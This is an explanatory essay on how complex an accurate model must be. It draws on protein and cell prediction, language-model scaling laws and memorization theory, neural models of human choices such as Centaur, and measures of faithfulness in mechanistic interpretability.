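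Proteins also share more structure that a model can use than cells do. They all obey the same physics, and many have thousands of relatives whose sequences contain clues about their shape. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of the databases used to find these relatives, the average score fell by 6.1 points out of 100, with very large losses on a few proteins. Cells have common responses too, but simple averages already capture much of them. The remaining effects are cell-specific, and there may be no equivalent of related sequences to reveal them, though this is only a conjecture.

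Measurements of cells are also much noisier than those of proteins. Good experiments locate most of a protein's atoms to within a fraction of an ångström, whereas measuring a cell's RNA destroys the cell and misses much of the RNA. Most genes barely respond, so a network that minimises its average squared error can do fairly well by always predicting the average response. *Diversity by Design* (2025) tested this explanation by giving more weight in training to the genes that respond, and the models improved. Less noisy data might help the networks further, as it did with rainfall, but that experiment didn't test this.

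Model builders most often attribute this difference to the amount of data. Experimenters had determined the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins by the time of AlphaFold 2. The two larger datasets used to test GEARS covered only 1,092 and 1,543 genes that had been switched off. Each dataset included more than 170,000 cells, but cells with the same gene switched off are mostly repeat measurements of one example. Experiments can also cover only a tiny fraction of the about 200 million possible pairs of human genes.

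The linear model improved with data from another cell line, so more data of the right kind can help, but that doesn't show that large models would overtake simple ones if they had enough of it. Johnny Yu of Tahoe Therapeutics says that "data is the bottleneck", though his company generates such data. Xaira Therapeutics reports that X-Cell follows the same scaling pattern as language models, which is some evidence that larger versions with more data will keep improving. We can't settle the question from the 2026 contest, because the teams used different methods as well as different data.

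## Language: many rare facts that have to be stored

Biologists have measured the effects of only a few thousand switched-off genes, whereas companies can train language models on trillions of words. With that much data, large models predict text far better than small ones. Long before the models became this good, linguists and computer scientists were arguing about whether such a model could explain language.

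### Chomsky's grammar and Norvig's reply

Chomsky hoped to explain every language with one set of principles and a few settings that differ between languages. One proposed yes-or-no setting would determine whether speakers can leave out subject pronouns. It would be on for Spanish, where a speaker can say "tengo hambre" ("have hunger") without a word for "I", and off for English, where a speaker normally says "I'm hungry".

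At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Chomsky complained that researchers using statistical models of language had adopted a new idea of scientific success, "approximating unanalyzed data". The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Norvig agrees that nobody can understand a model by looking at billions of parameters one at a time. But he thinks that accurate description has always been a large part of science, and that language is too messy to be described by a few grammatical settings. Even English speakers sometimes drop pronouns, as in "Looks like rain". Norvig also estimates that an adult speaker knows billions of facts about usage, such as that people call an important football match "the big game" and not "the large game".

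A spelling rule shows what a short theory can miss. Norvig checked "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of English text. "I before E" alone is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because "cie", as in "science", "society" and "ancient", is nearly three times as common as "cei". A table of every four-letter sequence would be much more accurate but give little insight into how spelling works.

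Short rules can also succeed where a table fails. In the sentence "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", any number of "evers" can come between the subject and the verb. Once the subject is more than ten words back, a model that predicts each word from the previous ten can't use it to predict "fiddles" rather than "fiddle". The rule that a verb agrees with its subject takes one line and works at any distance. Norvig accepts this old objection of Chomsky's, but only against models that predict from a fixed number of previous words.

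Chomsky wanted a theory to explain which sentences are possible in a language and how people come to know this, while statistical modellers wanted to predict which words people will actually use. A perfect grammar would allow both "the big game" and "the large game", so we couldn't use it to predict which one a person will say. The success of large language models therefore doesn't rule out a compact grammar, and finding one wouldn't show that a small model can predict text.

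Large language models are still small compared with a plain table of word sequences. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a table that predicts each word from the previous two needs a quadrillion probabilities. A network with 100 billion parameters has one ten-thousandth as many numbers and predicts much better, so it must have found many regularities. Whether an accurate model must be complex depends on how much it still has to store after using them.

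### How the error falls as models grow

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss is in nats per token. E is the irreducible error. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

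For a model with one billion parameters, the size term is 406.4 / (10⁹)^0.34, or about 0.354 nats. For 100 billion parameters, it is about 0.074 nats.

These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered most of the data from the colours of the points in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the published exponents were rounded too coarsely. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The size term hardly changes and is now 0.357 for one billion parameters and 0.072 for 100 billion.

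Other checks did not overturn the main results either. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this made no meaningful difference. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a bias in a popular shortcut for choosing a model's size. Fitting the whole formula directly, as Besiroglu and colleagues did, largely avoids this bias.

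With the corrected constants, the formula gives these losses:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| Large example | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

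Going from one billion to 100 billion parameters lowers the size term by 0.285 nats, so the model gives the actual next token about a third more probability on average. Halving the size term takes about seven times as many parameters, and no finite number of parameters brings it to zero.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the loss of a predictor that assigns every possible next token its true probability. Estimates of E come from extending a curve beyond every model in the data, and nobody has measured it directly. The two fits differ by 0.12 nats, which is more than the whole size term at 100 billion parameters. E also depends on how much earlier text the predictor is given. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that in many sources characters keep getting easier to predict as the context grows, up to at least 10,000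 characters.

Scaling laws don't show that large models are necessary. Taken literally, the formula implies that no finite transformer could be maximally accurate, but it describes the networks that one training method produced. A better method might find a more accurate network of the same size.

### Rare items and the shape of the curve

A language with many rare items could produce a size term like this one. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The hundredth most common word therefore appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one, and most of the vocabulary is rare.

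Suppose predicting text depends on many separate facts, the r-th most common fact is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/r^1.35, and a model learns the most common facts first until it runs out of room. A model with room for k facts would then lack the fact it needs in a share of cases roughly proportional to 1/k^0.35. With room for 100 times as many facts, that share would fall to about a fifth. The size term also falls to about a fifth between one billion and 100 billion parameters.

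Researchers have worked out more careful versions of this idea. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analysed a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one through a narrow bottleneck. They showed that Zipf's law can make the avoidable error fall with the model's width as it does in real scaling laws, and their curves closely matched experiments on two collections of English text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) sets out the assumptions needed to derive scaling laws from word frequencies.

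In a sharper test of the data term, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted its exponent from two measurable properties of a text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. They used no adjustable parameters and no list of facts, and their predictions closely matched networks trained on two datasets. So a power law alone doesn't show that a model is using its parameters to store rare facts.

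### Why a learner has to memorize rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues more directly that accurate models have to store rare facts. It treats the data as a mixture of many types, such as the species and poses in a set of bird photographs. Some types are common, but the many rare ones together make up a large share of the data.

For example, suppose that a learner has 1,000 examples and has to give the right answer for each type. Nobody can work out the answer for one type from the answers for others. A few common types make up 40% of all cases, and the rest are as follows:

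| Types | Number of types | Frequency of each | Expected number seen exactly once | Share of future cases those cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 18.4% |
| Very rare | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |

The learner sees about 283 types exactly once. Memorizing the answer for an uncommon type helps with one future case in 1,000, while memorizing the answer for a very rare type is almost useless. But the learner can't tell which types are very rare, because each has appeared once. If it doesn't memorize single examples, it will have to guess on 18.5% of future cases. To avoid this, it has to store all the answers, including the 99 that are almost useless.

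Feldman proves a general version. Let τ be the average share of future cases that belong to a type, given that the type appeared once in the training data. Then

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of types seen once that the model gets wrong)

In the example, τ is about 0.65/1,000. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. In that case, τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. With ten possible answers, the best achievable error is around 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit those examples has an error about seven percentage points higher.

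The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know in advance which types are common. It matters only if many answers can't be inferred from the others, because a network's simplicity bias doesn't help with those answers. The tail also has to include types with a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If every type were either common or extremely rare, τ would be tiny and memorizing single examples would be pointless.

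When the answers are independent, the most accurate model must be large too. With ten possible answers, each takes about 3.3 bits to store, so the 10,500 types in the table take about 35,000 bits. A shorter model could get them all right only by luck, however much data or computing power its designer had. This is the best support so far for Linehan's view that some theories have to be vast.

How far it applies to language depends on how many of the facts in text are independent. People's dates of birth and the names of villages are mostly independent. Spelling and word meanings have many exceptions but also many patterns, so a good model can store them more compactly.

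### Having to keep nearly everything

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that a learner may have to store much more than the answers to its training examples. Suppose there are n training examples, each described by d bits. For certain tasks, any learning algorithm whose error is close to the lowest achievable with n examples must produce a model that retains a fixed fraction of all n × d bits, whatever kind of model it produces.

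One of their tasks is to recognise which type an example belongs to, where each type fixes some of the d features and leaves the others random. Someone who has seen only one photograph of a rare bird has a similar problem. They can't tell which details belong to the species and which come from the lighting, so they have to remember every detail in case it matters. Another task, a simplified version of language modelling, is to predict the next symbol in a sequence. A near-optimal model for this task has to contain almost all the information in a large subset of its training examples.

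The proofs assume that the learner knows what kind of problem it faces but not the details, that it sees many types only once, and that the types are independent. Brown and colleagues call independence a significant simplification for language and images, but they expect weaker results to hold without it.

A more important caveat for our question is that for some of these tasks a far smaller model would do almost as well, but nobody could find it from n examples. Such a model takes on the order of n × log(n/ε) × log d bits, where ε is the error it adds. With 10,000 examples of a million bits each and an ε of 0.01, that comes to about 4 million bits, ignoring constant factors, while the examples take up 10 billion. With more data, the learner could tell which features are random and leave them out. So the theorem shows that people with limited data may need a large model even when a small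 one would do almost as well.

### Removing the memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the long-tail theory on photographs. They counted an image's label as memorized if a network usually gets it right after training on that image but usually gets it wrong otherwise. Checking every image separately would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each network a random 70% of the images. An image's memorization score is the fraction of networks trained on it that label it correctly, minus the fraction for networks not trained on it. If those fractions are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.7.

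About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Some had wrong labels or were hard to make out, and others were correctly labelled but unusual. Removing all of these images before training new networks lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points.

The memorized images were therefore more useful than average, as the theory predicts, but not by much. A network could also be trained without a third of the data and lose only a few points of accuracy, so most of its accuracy came from patterns that many images share.

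Feldman and Zhang found stronger support for the theory in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They identified 1,015 pairs in which memorizing one training image made a network much more likely to classify one particular test image correctly. These pairs involved 888 test images, and for 774 of them only a single training image had such an effect. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy. The strongest effects mostly came from near-duplicates, such as photographs from the same session, which are a flaw in how the dataset was assembled. But over 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those came from different pictures that looked alike.

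Handwritten digits gave only 35 such pairs, probably because digits vary much less and each has thousands of examples. How much a model needs to memorize therefore depends on the data.

Limiting memorization also tends to make models less accurate. Differentially private training restricts how much any one example can affect the finished model. In an experiment Feldman cites, this training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Some of the drop may come from the noise the method adds to training rather than from reduced memorization.

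These tests used images, but *SoK*, a review of research on memorization (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), notes similar evidence for text. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theory groups unusual but valid examples with errors. A model would be better off storing only the valid ones, but to do that it needs extra information, such as a second example or a person who checks the labels, and Feldman's learner has neither.

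### How many facts fit in a parameter

To find out how many facts a language model can hold, researchers have trained models on invented facts. In a common version of the test, a program makes up biographies, giving each person a random birthday, home town, employer and so on. Nothing in one biography helps to predict another, so the model has to store each one. Each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name.

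Allen-Zhu and Li report in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that models can store at most about two bits of such knowledge per parameter. At that rate, each biography needs about 24 parameters. The limit stayed the same when they stored each parameter in eight bits. A model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than all the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

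*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, but it counts everything a model retains about its particular training data, not only facts. As the training data grew, models memorized until they reached capacity, then began to memorize less and generalize more.

Other estimates of the size needed are much larger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize Wikidata, a public database of facts, even after 100 passes through it. Repetition probably explains part of the disagreement, since models store a fact much more reliably after seeing it many times. Real text mentions most rare facts only a few times, so the two-bit figure may be closer to a ceiling than to what an ordinary language model achieves.

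Even so, the largest models have far more than seven billion parameters. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right, reference-book facts alone can't explain why those models are so large. The other parameters may store facts too obscure for reference books, patterns of usage like those Norvig describes, or skills such as arithmetic, and some may be wasted.

### Smaller models that match larger ones

There was certainly waste in the models of the early 2020s. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects.

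*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often deliberately train on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. By the corrected formula, a model with about seven billion parameters could match Gopher's loss with unlimited data. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that its Qwen3 models, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, did about as well as earlier Qwen models roughly twice their size that were trained on 18 trillion.

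A model can also reuse its parameters by passing its input through the same layers several times. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. Looping did not let the models store more facts per parameter in the test with invented biographies. They did well on the benchmarks because they were better at combining the facts they had.

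This suggests that skills fit into a smaller model more easily than facts do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses this difference to estimate the size of models whose developers haven't disclosed it. It tests them on obscure facts, because the number of rare facts a model stores rises roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. A small model that matches an older, larger one on an exam or a coding test may therefore store fewer obscure facts, and the exam won't reveal this if it mostly covers well-known ones.

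### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to keep rare facts in its parameters if it can look them up. RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2021, searches a store of text for passages similar to the one it is reading and uses them to predict what comes next. With a store of two trillion tokens, it predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with about one twenty-fifth as many parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues say the effect is similar to training on about ten times as much data.

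RETRO's network is much smaller than GPT-3, but the whole system is larger once you count the store of text it looks facts up in. At two bytes per token, the store takes up about four terabytes, while GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 0.35 terabytes at 16 bits each. Looking facts up moved the complexity out of the network but increased the total description length, because a store keeps whole passages while a network keeps a compressed version of them.

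If the rare facts really are independent, they have to be stored somewhere in the system, and the designer can choose only where. The store could be counted as an input rather than part of the model, like the databases that AlphaFold 2 searches for related proteins. A small network may then be close to the most accurate model for inputs that include the store, but its success doesn't show that a small model could predict text without one.

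Keeping facts in a separate store still has practical advantages. Several models can share one store, and its owner can add new facts without retraining anything. The store is also easier to understand, since a person can find the passage that gives a wrong date and correct it. To correct the same date inside a network, they would first have to find which of its billions of parameters encode it.

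## Human choices: using large models to find small ones

A language model has to store many facts, but people's choices in a simple laboratory task depend on few. A large network that predicts those choices well may therefore be using regularities that a much smaller model could also express. Some psychologists now use large networks to look for such regularities.

### Estimating how much of behaviour is predictable

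Someone who chooses between the same two gambles several times may not pick the same one every time, so part of any theory's error is irreducible.

Suppose people take the first of two gambles 70% of the time, and a theory predicts 50%. Its average loss is 0.693 nats per choice. The best possible forecast, 70%, still has a loss of 0.611 nats, so a better theory could reduce the loss by at most 0.082 nats.

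In a real experiment nobody knows that the right figure is 70%, but a flexible network trained on enough choices can estimate it. Its error on new choices is an estimate of the irreducible error. Psychologists call the corresponding level of performance the noise ceiling. At least this much of the behaviour is predictable, but the remaining error may not all be noise, because a better network might reduce it.

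Researchers can also compare the theory with the network one choice at a time. Suppose a theory gives a choice a probability of 10% and the person makes it anyway. If the network also gave it 10%, the person probably just did something unlikely. If the network gave it 80%, the theory is probably missing something. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths named this method scientific regret minimization in 2020. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a study of 82.8 million moves in a four-in-a-row game, in which researchers used a network to find systematic failures in a model of how players plan. The raw data alone would not have revealed these failures.

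### Nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, applied this idea to risky choices. They collected people's choices between the two gambles in each of 9,831 pairs. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 pairs.

The classical theories give each gamble a value and predict that people will usually prefer the higher one. Take a gamble with a 50% chance of winning $20 and a 50% chance of losing $10. Its expected value is $5. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff x with a subjective utility u(x). If losses count double, for example, the value of this gamble falls to zero. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability p with a subjective weight w(p):

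value of a gamble = sum of u(x) × w(p) over its outcomes

Earlier researchers had proposed formulas for the curves u and w. Peterson and colleagues kept the structure of each theory but let a neural network learn the curves. They then relaxed the structure in stages, until the last network could compute any function of the two gambles. They trained each model on about 9,000 pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. Accuracy here is the share of pairs for which the model and most participants favoured the same gamble:

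| Model | What it can represent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | one learned curve for payoffs | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | learned curves for payoffs and probabilities | 82.3% |
| Unconstrained network | any function of both gambles | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | a blend of curves that depends on the pair | 84.2% |

The learned curves resembled the classical ones but predicted better than any formula theorists had proposed. The unconstrained network predicted better still, so the classical theories were missing predictable patterns in people's choices. The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which neither classical theory allows.

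To find out what kind of dependence mattered, the researchers looked for the pairs of gambles on which the simpler theories' predictions were worst relative to the network's. In many of these pairs, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Others offered a choice between a likely loss and high uncertainty. This suggested that people use different strategies for different problems.

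The researchers therefore built the mixture of theories in the last row of the table. It has two utility curves, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. Two further networks control the blend of curves for each pair of gambles. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model uses neither the curves nor the networks and predicts a fixed probability that people will choose that gamble.

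The mixture kept about three quarters of the unconstrained network's gain in accuracy over prospect theory. Its average squared error was slightly lower than the network's, and it needed less training data. Anyone can inspect the four curves, but the rule for blending them is still inside a network. Peterson and colleagues found that the highest payoff, the lowest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility curve the model would use, but this only summarizes the rule.

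A noise ceiling is also specific to a dataset and reflects its flaws. In this dataset, people's choices were split unusually close to 50/50 when one gamble was clearly better, perhaps because some participants were answering carelessly. A network can learn to predict careless answers too, so not everything a theory fails to predict is worth adding to it.

The human theories tended to beat the networks when there was only as much data as earlier experiments had provided. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple, and that they will have to become more complex as datasets grow. The mixture is a mild example, since it is more complex than prospect theory but is made mostly of familiar parts.

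### Networks with one to four units

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses networks small enough to study directly. In one of its tasks, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One option gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point the probabilities swap without warning.

A recurrent neural network summarizes the past in a few numbers, called units, and updates them after every trial, much as the forecaster tracked the two-state source by updating a single belief. Classical learning models also summarize the past this way, but a researcher chooses the update formula. One common formula moves an option's value part of the way towards the latest reward.

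Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks to individual subjects in six tasks. They compared the animal networks with more than 30 classical models and the human ones with more than ten. These are some of the results:

| Task | Subjects | Units needed for the best predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two options that swap | 2 monkeys | 2 |
| Choices that usually lead to one of two places | 4 rats | 2 |
| The same, but the routes also swap | 17 mice | 4 |
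| Three more complex tasks | 918 to 1,961 people each | 5 to 20 |

The small networks predicted the animals' choices better than every classical model, and larger networks did no better. In the human tasks, even networks with two to four units beat the classical models that tracked the same number of quantities. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvements were small.

Although these networks have tiny memories, one with only one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models have two to ten. The networks therefore needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to overtake the classical models, but the people had done only 150 to 200 each. So the researchers trained a large network on all the subjects together, then distilled it into a tiny one for each person. For one typical mouse, the same method cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

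The researchers also tested the method on simulated subjects whose rules they knew. The tiny networks predicted these subjects as well as the true rules did, and the best network had as many units as the true rule had variables. With real animals, though, adding units sometimes made the predictions worse because there were too few trials to fit them, so more trials might reveal more complex behaviour.

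A network with one unit is easy to interpret. In the monkeys' task, its whole memory is a preference for one option over the other. Each trial has four possible results, since the monkey picks one of two options and either gets a reward or doesn't. Four curves, each showing how one result changes the preference, therefore describe the whole model.

An ideal reasoner who knew the task would treat a failure of one option much like a success of the other. The monkey's failures instead moved it towards having no preference, as in standard models of learning from reward. Its curves also bent in a way that the classical models did not capture, because how fast the monkey learned depended on how strong its preference already was.

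A network with two units revealed another habit. After an unrewarded choice, the value of that option drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in the usual models of forgetting. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a classical model, the resulting short formula predicted nearly as well as the two-unit network they had used to find it.

### A language model trained on 160 experiments

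Both of these projects needed a large dataset for each kind of task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a single model intended for many tasks. Centaur is the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, trained further on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each person's session is written out as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and any feedback.

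Centaur had an average loss of 0.44 nats per response on people who were not in its training data. Psychologists' specialized models averaged 0.56, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave the actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialized models. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments compared.

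This comparison put the specialized models at some disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each of them with one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adjust to each person using their earlier responses. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between people that the specialized models could have captured if fitted to each person separately.

Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data. When researchers changed the story behind a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, its loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a specialized model. Its training had included tasks with two options, and on a similar task with three, its loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for a specialized model.

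Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to improve a small model. In the experiment they picked, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what people were doing. It suggested that they counted positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this rule had an AIC score of 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but far worse than Centaur's 72.5. (Lower is better.)

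The researchers next looked at the ten choices on which Centaur most outperformed the rule. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies:

score = σ × (x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/4 + x₄/8) + (1 − σ) × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

Each x is 1 if that expert's rating is positive and 0 if not, with the most reliable expert first. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes one product, while the two least reliable experts like the other. The strict rule picks the second product. With σ = 0.8, the first product scores 1.0 and the second 0.7, so the new model favours the first.

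The new model's AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. It has two adjustable numbers for each person, σ and one for how consistently the person follows the scores. So on this task, a model that fits on one line was about as accurate as one with 70 billion parameters.

### Whether Centaur explains anything

Many cognitive scientists doubt that Centaur is itself a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mental mechanisms and could in principle fit data that have nothing to do with people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's responses doesn't show that a system produces them the way people do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. Critics quoted in *Researchers claim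 their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025) point to its superhuman memory for digits.

These objections seem right about explanation, but Centaur can still be used to measure how much a theory misses. For this use, the source of Centaur's accuracy matters more. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. If a theory predicts less accurately than Centaur only because it ignores such habits, we learn little from the gap about how people think about the task.

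Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks with the instructions removed or replaced. When the instructions told it always to answer J, Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks, though it did worse than with the original instructions. Given only the past choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions.

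The test with the false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text still included the choices of people who had never received that instruction and often hadn't answered J. A good forecaster would expect those people to keep choosing as they had before.

In 2026, Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight smaller models trained on the same data. Averaged over 27 experiments, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing when the instructions were missing. When the researchers replaced what people had seen and the feedback they had received with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing. They did even worse when given only the past choices. This suggests the models relied heavily on the content of the tasks. But they had never trained on text with these gaps, so some of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar format. The test doesn't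 show how well a model trained only on past choices could do.

### What the extra parameters buy

Oh and Gobet also found that Centaur doesn't need 70 billion parameters to predict how new people behave in familiar experiments. A model with 600 million parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur once they let the extra training change more of the smaller model.

Larger models were much better on experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size reduced the loss, in nats, for two families of language models:

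| Test | Qwen3, before training on choices | Qwen3, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.177 | 0.026 |
| New experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

After training on people's choices, small models predicted familiar experiments nearly as well as large ones did, but large models kept most of their advantage on new experiments. Only three of the 14 trained models beat the best untrained model on the new experiments. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models give trustworthy noise ceilings only for the kinds of experiment they were trained on. They agree with the critics that the models are not theories of cognition.

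This matters for psychologists who hope to try out new experiments on simulated participants. Musslick (2025) compares the possible benefits of a reliable simulator to those of AlphaFold. The formula for product ratings can't serve as such a simulator, because it makes no predictions about memory tests or games. A collection of short models might cover more kinds of experiment, and researchers have started to automate the search for them. Oh and Gobet cite a system called GeCCo, which uses a language model to write small cognitive models as computer code, and report that these matched or beat both Centaur and the best handmade models. Nobody has yet shown that such a collection could match a large model on kinds of experiment it was not built for.

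## Explaining a large network: how much detail a faithful account needs

Psychologists have used large networks to find small models of people, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, look for small models of the networks themselves. An explanation of a network is also a model, with the network as the system and its behaviour as the target, so researchers can make it simpler by giving up some accuracy, as with other models.

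A network is much easier to study than a person. A researcher can run it on the same input a million times, read every number inside it and change any of them. Given the same text, it computes the same probabilities for the next word each time, so there is no irreducible error. A complete copy of the network is therefore a perfectly accurate model of it, but useless as an explanation. Researchers want to know how much error they must accept to get an explanation short enough for a person to use.

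### Measuring faithfulness

A faithful explanation matches what the network actually computes. To test one, researchers often replace part of the network with whatever the explanation predicts for that part, then check how much of the network's performance survives. One common score is

faithfulness = (loss with the part removed − loss with the explanation in its place) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

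Suppose a network has a loss of 2.0 nats on French text, and one neuron seems to respond to French words. Removing the neuron raises the loss to 2.5. A researcher then puts the neuron back but sets its activation by a rule, high on French words and zero elsewhere, and the loss falls to 2.1. The rule recovers 0.4 of the 0.5 nats that removing the neuron added, so its faithfulness is 80%.

The score depends on the test text. If the neuron also responds to Italian words, the same rule could score close to zero on Italian text. The score also depends on how researchers remove an activation. They may set it to zero, freeze it at its average value, or choose the value that does the most damage, and an explanation that looks nearly complete under one method can look poor under another.

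### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, the obvious part of a network to explain, "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a network in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A hundred neurons can form 4,950 such pairs.

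A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of features, each a fixed pattern of activations. At each step, it rebuilds the original network's activations by adding up a few of these features. If each feature has a clear meaning, a person can read the short list of active features instead of thousands of mixed activations. Allowing more features at once makes the reconstruction more accurate but the list harder to read.

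In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained autoencoders of increasing size to reconstruct the activations of GPT-4. The error fell as the number of features grew. But even with 16 million features, replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones raised its loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

According to the corrected scaling formula for language models, a tenfold cut in computing, shared equally between parameters and training tokens, raises the loss by roughly 0.07 nats per token for a model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens. That lowers the probability of the actual next token by only about 7%, but it is a quarter of the reduction in loss from growing the model from one billion parameters to 100 billion. The lost information may consist largely of rare features, since a dictionary too small to hold every feature can keep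 the most information by omitting the least common ones.

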